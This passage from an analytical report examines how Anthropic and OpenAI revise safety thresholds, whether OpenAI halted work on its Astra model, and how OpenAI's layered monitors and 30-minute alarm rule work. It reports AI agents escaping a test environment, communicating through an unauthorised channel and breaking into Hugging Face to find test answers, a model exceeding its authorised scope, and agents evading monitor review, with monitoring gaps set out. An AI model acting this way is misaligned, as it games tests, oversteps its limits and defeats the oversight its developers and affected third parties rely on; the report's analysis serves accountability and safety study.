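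The threshold for automated AI research changed too. Under the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model meets it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing and better algorithms combined, a year at double the pace brings about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

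Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would have expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before that help became important. Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its former pace. The tools would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. This is sensible, but the same definition decides which models count as "highly capable", so each time Anthropic rewrites it, the company also changes when its remaining commitments to delay can apply.

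### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels and four tracked abilities. The April 2025 version changed nearly every part of it.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked abilities | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
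| Condition for release | Risk of Medium or below, tested with safeguards in place | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| One route to Critical in cybersecurity | Exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Exploits them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit test results | Third parties test models when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
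| Careless competitors | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements under certain conditions |

OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. Low had no consequences, but Medium was the highest risk allowed for release, as measured by tests that staff were to repeat with the safeguards in place. In the new version, an advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Stein-Perlman's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that the safeguards would work.

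OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which a release must stop. Its first worked example in 2023 was a model that reached High in persuasion, meaning that it could influence people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent". In that example, OpenAI would not release the model until safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium. It now deals with persuasion through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

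OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Persuasion fits poorly with a definition based on deaths and economic damage. But in 2023 OpenAI had called the most persuasive models a potential weapon for "controlling nation-states", and it did not explain why that danger had become less serious.

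The cybersecurity change instead made the trigger easier to reach. The 2023 wording required a model to exploit flaws in all software, which hardly any model could do, so it might never have applied. OpenAI used the revised trigger in September 2026, when it placed its Astra model at the Critical level. It cited the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, a description that closely follows the 2025 wording.

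### The clause about careless competitors

OpenAI's adjustment clause lets the company lower its requirements when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This assumes that attackers would use the competitor's model instead, which holds only if that model is as capable and as easy to use as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's, but this is a weak limit if the competitor has almost none. If OpenAI blocked 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor blocked 10 per cent, OpenAI could meet this condition by blocking 11 per cent. The stronger limit is that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, but OpenAI judges that itself.

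Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the advisory group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The clause requires OpenAI to confirm what a competitor has done and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, but OpenAI doesn't have to do either for this routine judgement.

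OpenAI's clause still keeps more of the original promise than Anthropic's rewrite does. OpenAI may do less only after showing that a competitor is careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its competitors are behind or careful.

### An update that came too late

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only on 18 August 2026, after finding that Astra might already have reached that level and after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing.

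Two weeks later OpenAI classed Astra as Critical. It set out the safeguards for Astra in the announcement itself, which still linked to the April 2025 framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by 18 November, the date of its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its precautions.

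OpenAI was adding precautions rather than loosening them, but it had to decide what the Critical level required when it already had a model at that level. Writing a trigger in advance is supposed to prevent this.

### The case for treating commitments as drafts

Karnofsky (2024) gave the best defence of these revisions, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, before most of them were made. He points out that reaching the nuclear industry's standards could take decades and that AI companies are not waiting. He therefore wants companies to treat commitments as they treat products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He thinks critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

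Companies need to be able to revise their thresholds so that they can correct mistakes. Anthropic originally planned to require ASL-3 protections for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify those protections, and it changed the threshold so that reaching it would prompt further tests instead. If critics treat every revision as a betrayal, other companies will probably write thresholds that are too vague to need revising.

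The comparison with products is imperfect because customers complain when an app stops working, whereas a weak safety commitment may go unnoticed outside the company until it fails. The number of revisions is also a poor measure of their quality, since Anthropic's nine versions in under three years would look impressive whether they made the policy stricter or looser.

### The case that an amendable promise does not bind

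Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The problem is worse for a pledge to pause, which matters only when a company has a valuable model and lacks the safeguards it needs. The people who must keep the pledge then have the most reason to change it, and the power to do so. Employees and competitors can expect this, as the families in Kydland and Prescott's example expect the levee, and may plan for a company that will not pause.

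A company can also respond to a breach by changing the rule. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Its explanation, that frequent deadlines led to rushed testing, was reasonable, but a company that sets its own deadlines can extend any it doesn't want to keep.

The promises still had some effect. Revisions need the board's approval and attract criticism, which makes the promises harder to abandon. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build the classifiers it used for ASL-3, and that it could do so at reasonable cost. But it rewrote the part of the policy that it expected to be too burdensome to follow. This record suggests that such promises can get safeguards built, but it gives little reason to rely on them to halt development.

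### Telling learning from retreat

Five questions help to separate the two. Did the company change the rule shortly before a model would have triggered it? Did the change loosen the rule? Could outsiders see and criticise the new text before it took effect? Were the reasons about the danger, or about cost and competition? Did anyone outside the company have to agree to the change?

| Change | Timing | Effect | Main stated reason |
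|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops the promise to define ASL-4 | Under two months before it activated ASL-3 | Looser | Abilities do not come in levels |
| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause | Before reaching the higher levels, but expecting to | Looser | Competitors and governments |
| OpenAI removes persuasion | No announced model at High | Looser | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |
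| OpenAI rewords Critical for cybersecurity | About 16 months before Astra | Stricter | A clearer link between abilities and risks |

The effects of changes are most informative when viewed across many revisions. If the first thresholds were honest guesses, some should turn out too strict and others too lax, so learning should loosen some and tighten others. OpenAI's 2025 changes went in both directions, and its cybersecurity rewording is the clearest case of learning. Anthropic retreated when it dropped its pledge to pause, though it explained the decision openly. It may be right that pausing on its own would do harm, but it gave up an obligation without evidence that the danger had shrunk.

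Neither company does well on giving notice of threshold changes or requiring consent for them. OpenAI (2025) announced in February that it was revising its thresholds but did not include the proposed wording, and it published the new thresholds two months later. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect. Its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created as an independent check, but does not need the Trust's consent. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, so it could also give the Trust a veto over looser thresholds.

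A delay before new rules take effect, as Kydland and Prescott suggested, would also help. A company could apply stricter thresholds immediately but looser ones only to models it has not yet begun to train. It would sometimes have to keep a mistaken rule for one more model, unless an outside body agreed to waive it.

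## Whether AI companies stop when a threshold says so

A stopping rule commits an AI company to halt training or release until stated protections are in place. It is the hardest kind of if-then commitment to keep, because a company that stops work on an unfinished model loses time against its rivals, while adding safeguards to a finished model uses some computing power and annoys some customers. OpenAI's framework had a stopping rule for the Critical level. The company's Astra model tested that rule in August 2026, before OpenAI had made its promised update to the framework.

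### What the rule required

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework's table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

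The halt therefore ends once OpenAI has written an adequate standard, even if it has not yet met that standard. Any work that resumes still needs safeguards under the separate passage. If OpenAI had already written an adequate standard, the halt could last only a few hours.

The rule leaves unclear whether "further development" means only training the model or also includes testing it, using it inside the company and training its successors. The framework also doesn't specify whether OpenAI must halt when it suspects that a model is Critical or only once it has decided so. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level, but the order to halt appears only beside the threshold itself.

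### Four weeks in August

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security standard |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
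| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements by 18 August, but "a significant number" of workloads were still paused.

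By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so staff built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

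One route to the Critical level requires attacks of this kind on "many" critical systems. OpenAI classed the model as Critical even though it could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

In OpenAI's defence, when it decided on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it had already described the controls that such a model needed, so the condition for ending a halt was met. It had also begun restricting work more than three weeks earlier, on the basis of doubt alone. Stopping only the work that lacked the new controls arguably achieved the purpose of a halt. Under the framework, OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, at least when it assesses releases.

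The case against OpenAI starts with the fact that it had not published a standard for the Critical level by 7 August. On 18 August it wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks and had started to implement them. Some Astra work continued during this period, even though the standard for ending a halt was probably unfinished for at least part of it.

OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. When it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused partially instead of halting as prescribed. OpenAI can reply that Astra was not formally Critical until September. But if doubt does not trigger the halt, a company can avoid the halt by not classifying a model as Critical until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI announced Astra's classification in the same post in which it expressed confidence in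 the safeguards.

The framework uses the word "halt", but journalists described the obligation in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing model development at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

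The case against OpenAI is stronger on the rule's wording than on its purpose. Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would hardly have expected training to continue wherever the new controls were ready. But the halt is meant to prevent unprotected work, and OpenAI says the Astra work that continued met the new requirements.

It is also unclear how much the threshold was responsible for the stopping. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but later wrote that the two-week pause had followed its agents' attack on that company in July. It did not give the dates of the pause, which may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI delayed the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, to get safer training conditions and more evidence about how the models behaved. The restrictions most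 clearly tied to the threshold are the pause announced on 7 August and the extra monitoring of Astra that began at the same time. Fortune described the August measures as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

The decision to release Astra also depended on OpenAI's judgement. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further filters for requests the model did not refuse, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also set tasks that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework sets no numerical limit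 on the remaining risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were enough.

### Pauses without a threshold

Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

The framework sets no level of disobedience at which OpenAI must stop a release. It lists reliably following instructions as one of several grounds on which OpenAI may argue that a model is safe. The framework may still have influenced the decision, because a model with Astra's hacking skills needs protection against its own unauthorised actions, and the poor test results would have weakened OpenAI's case that this protection was sufficient. But nobody could have predicted from the text what result would lead OpenAI to shelve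 the model.

Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage, before training began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January 2027. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic's safety and security work was not good enough by then. Smaller research projects continued.

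Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the security and safety standards it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models. It had moved dozens of technical staff to this work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so it did more in November than that decision might have suggested. A voluntary pause gives little assurance about the next one, though a sceptic about written triggers could point to both companies and argue that they will stop when they see a good reason. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

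Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He gave no indicator or threshold for stopping in this promise. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to discover that it could no longer build AI safely and then to stop.

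### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by a software developer, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when the security work is finished.

The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's share prospectus. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus is weaker evidence of the motive, because late chips or unfinished research could also have caused a delay, and safety is the more flattering explanation.

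OpenAI's August pauses are no easier to check. The public can't see a halt inside a data centre the way it can see that a product has not gone on sale, so OpenAI's own posts are the main source for which work stopped, which work met the new requirements and when the largest run resumed.

Outside evaluators working within the companies could check these claims if they had access to training schedules and computing records. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Zvi welcomes the promise but reports that evaluators are getting less access than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

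### What the companies say it cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. Neither statement includes a figure for what the delay cost.

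Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by delaying six weeks. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's earlier claim that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

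Both companies have an interest in emphasising how much a pause costs them, because an expensive pause makes them look more sincere and strengthens the argument that competitors should have to pause too. The prospectus is again the more credible source. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

Critics have offered two weak reasons to think that the delay cost little. The first is that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November, but a model that had only started pretraining that month would not have been on sale yet. The second is that its shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay, by more than 10 per cent at one point. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and the price was recovering from a fall the week before.

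### A waiting period between models

Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei describes the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. He wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, for models much more capable than earlier ones.

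A fixed wait slows development more as development gets faster. The table uses invented building times and assumes that work on each model cannot start until the previous model is available to help.

| Time to build the next model | Full cycle with a 14-day wait | Full cycle with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 5 days | 19 days | 95 days |

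The 14-day wait makes the cycle only 8 per cent longer in the first row, while the 90-day wait makes it 19 times as long in the last. However quickly the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

Development has sped up, but people still do much of the work. Tech Trenches describes a study that METR conducted inside Anthropic from August to October. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than to work alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, a 14-day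 wait is a modest restriction now but could become a serious one.

The exemption for safety research may weaken the commitment. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but may also make it more useful for research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone who will check that the 14 days are observed or publish a record of how staff used the model.

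### The problem of rivals

A company that pauses alone may fall behind without making the world safer. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed safety standards that all the leading developers would share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they complain of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They cite a pause in September that they say did real competitive harm.

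Whether better information would solve the problem depends on what the companies want. The invented figures below show how much one company values each outcome.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company continues | 3 | 2 |

This company prefers to pause if its rival also pauses. If it assigns probability q to the rival pausing, its expected payoff is 4q from pausing and 3q + 2(1 − q) from continuing, so it should pause when q is above two thirds. A shared standard with reliable reporting could raise q above that level even without a penalty for continuing.

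But suppose continuing while the rival pauses is worth 5, because the company could take the rival's customers. Continuing is then better whatever the rival does, so knowing the rival's plans would not change the company's choice. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make pausing better whatever the rival does. OpenAI's proposal fits the first situation, and Amodei's call for a law fits this one.

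### Thresholds by agreement

OpenAI proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers would pass only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Brockman has explained that this may get harder because developers now read the reasoning that models write out, and advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down.

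The main indicator would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N words or word fragments that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives the next three words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity is a precise number, so it is easier to use as a threshold than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

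News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity therefore has a version of the basis risk that affected the flood and typhoon triggers. Training that makes a model much better at planning attacks might barely change how well it predicts ordinary text. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity, which would reduce this problem, but people would again have to judge how to weigh the results.

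OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. Enforcement is the larger gap, since OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first threshold, named anyone to check compliance or said what would happen to a company that crossed it. Such an agreement might help companies that already want to pause together, but it would do little to stop one that prefers to race ahead.

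### Thresholds in law

Amodei wants a qualified public agency to set capability thresholds, though he has not proposed any values for them either. The agency could block a company from training or releasing a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Companies would have to assess the risks when they began training a model or using it internally, not just before release, so the rules would cover a case like Astra's from the start.

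A law of this kind would address competitive pressure more directly, because a company that stopped at a threshold would know its American competitors had to stop there too. It would also take the decision away from people who lose sales by stopping. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that breaks the rules could endanger the public. Zvi agrees that regulation is necessary but doubts that mandatory tests and reports would be very effective, since companies could learn to satisfy them without becoming safer.

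An American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and two 90-day waits could use up all of it if the lead is only six months. Amodei therefore combines his proposal with tighter export controls on advanced chips, to slow China's progress while American companies take precautions.

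Others think the proposal is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Tech Trenches instead objects that Anthropic could bear the cost of compliance more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up, though Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

It is also unclear how far Anthropic would support strong powers to stop a model once a bill was being negotiated. Tech Trenches describes a draft that the company had promoted to Congress and that became public in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In an essay six weeks later, Amodei proposed letting regulators act when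 a model crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, before anyone could show that a disaster was imminent.

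## Alarms that stop AI work unless someone clears them

With a capability threshold, a company has weeks to test a model and argue about the results. But AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, can break into another company's servers within days. In August 2026, OpenAI described a much faster trigger for its own research. If its monitoring system detects that an agent has probably breached a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

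### The alarm that did not stop a test

OpenAI adopted the rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The agents escaped their test environment, shared information through a channel they were not supposed to have, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", though OpenAI had received earlier warnings.

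| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | A team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know how agents were communicating |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
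| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | A third alert | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The alert of 27 June is the most instructive, because staff investigated it, found the right cause and let the test continue. OpenAI's technical report does not explain why they let it continue. They may have expected a test of hacking to produce activity that looked like hacking.

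The June alert called in people who could decide whether to act, so it worked as a discretionary trigger. Under the August rule, staff would have needed to show that the alert was false, but the alert was genuine. The rule might not have applied, however, because the alert came from an ordinary security tool and the 30-minute deadline applies to alerts from a system that monitors the models' behaviour. OpenAI is developing a severity scale that would cover both kinds of alert.

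### From suspicion to pause

The monitoring system has four layers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an account of the company's post of 29 October:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious, at the price of many false alarms. The system also passes on a random 5 per cent of what they do not flag.
2. A second AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
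3. An investigating agent reads the whole history and can run code to reconstruct what happened.
4. For sensitive work, the system compares the history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Reading the whole history matters because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after earlier incidents, then began to monitor what a sequence of actions was leading to.

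OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm, so an agent could keep working for an hour before the alarm stops it. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator control of several groups of servers, but it may be too slow for more capable agents.

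Unlike the 15-minute limit for declaring a nuclear emergency, OpenAI's deadline leads directly to the costly step.

In August the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and any use of Astra with tools. By late October it also covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. The estimate leaves out the computing used to update models during training, so monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total.

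### A replay and a live escape

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

A replay is an easier test than a live event because the developers know what they are looking for. OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make a monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the replay used the same improvements, it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar escape. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

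The replay also ended with the alert, so it could not show whether staff would have stopped the test. The alert of 27 June reached people two weeks before the breach, and they let the work continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and used an outside account from 9 July. A warning some 30 hours before the breach of 11 July might therefore have protected Hugging Face but come too late to prevent all outside access. This makes it doubtful that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services", as OpenAI believes.

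Better evidence came on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken eight days to notice anything wrong after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. The 30-minute rule only requires staff to pause the activity that set off the alarm, so the wider pause was the managers' choice. They also chose when to end it, because the published rule has no condition for restarting. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued in August that pacing development is less about a fixed delay than about "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks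 first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Without a stated standard for restarting, outsiders cannot tell whether 11 days was enough.

One successful alarm does not show how often the monitors work. OpenAI knows only about the escapes that someone noticed, and its October post included no detection rates.

### If nobody answers the page

Fortune described the rule as a requirement to pause immediately once 30 minutes have passed. OpenAI's own wording is softer. Its teams are "expected to pause" the activity, and the technical report gives responders "the option to end" an experiment. Staff should therefore pause the work by default, but the agents keep working if nobody responds to the page.

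To close this gap, OpenAI was working in August on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not respond. At the end of October, it was still building a safeguard that would pause work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In November, it described a "Control Room" that stops further output from a model within 35 seconds of an order, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports. Someone still has to give the order, but the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not need to build an off switch for each project.

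Customers already get a more automatic version. According to OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can block an agent from continuing a conversation, but only for some types of request. OpenAI may have automated this stop first because interrupting one conversation costs little, while stopping a large training run leaves expensive hardware idle. Yet its most capable agents do much of their riskiest work inside the company.

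Paging also depends on the time of day. Only alerts about training the most advanced models can page staff at any hour, Diario TI reports. Alerts about other work go out during office hours, and alerts about internal Codex use are switched off. The Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation, which seems to fall into the office-hours group. The agents broke in on a Saturday. The alert in the replay would have come by Friday morning, so staff would probably have seen it in time, but an alert on Friday evening might have waited until Monday.

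### False alarms and tired responders

OpenAI limits paging because of false alarms, which are hard to avoid when real breaches are rare. Suppose the monitors check 100,000 agent sessions a day and ten involve a serious breach. The monitors catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in a thousand of the other sessions, or about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts are real, and spending half an hour on each alert would take more than 54 hours of staff time a day.

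If a later layer removes 95 per cent of the false alarms but also one real one, the team gets 13 alerts, eight of them real, and needs six and a half hours to review them. The filter makes the work manageable, but the monitors now miss two breaches a day instead of one.

Pausing by default still makes sense when many alarms are false. If stopping a run for a few hours costs $200,000 and a breach would cost $100 million (both invented figures), the cost-loss rule favours stopping whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.2 per cent. Even the unfiltered alerts, 8 per cent of which are real, would be well above that threshold.

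Staff who have cleared ninety false alarms may clear the next one after a glance. The rule requires them to determine "conclusively" that an alarm is false, but a tired responder can treat a familiar pattern as conclusive. OpenAI could check for this by recording the reason for each clearance and having someone else review a sample.

It also matters who answers the alarm, as Kaiser Permanente's use of nurses outside the hospital suggests. OpenAI pages its safety and security teams along with the researchers, who may lose time on their own experiment if they pause it. This is better than asking the researchers alone, but the published rule does not cover disagreements between the teams. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it.

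### What the monitors can miss

The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which does not always accurately describe what the model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's written reasoning, compared with earlier models. The rule may therefore work worst on the models where OpenAI needs it most.

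If OpenAI lowered a model's reward during training whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, the model might learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example. The classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity do not need written reasoning, but OpenAI is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

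METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the version of the system in use until 21 July. They found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that agents could sometimes delay or avoid review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses. METR first wrote that all of them were fixed, and corrected this on 29 October.

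OpenAI could redact confidential material from the test results. METR and Redwood's August report on the Hugging Face agents, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, had a similar arrangement, and one reader argued that nobody should call such work independent. That is a fair warning that outsiders may not have seen everything. But the October findings came out even though they were embarrassing for OpenAI, so the reviewers added something the company's own replay could not.

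### Duties after an incident

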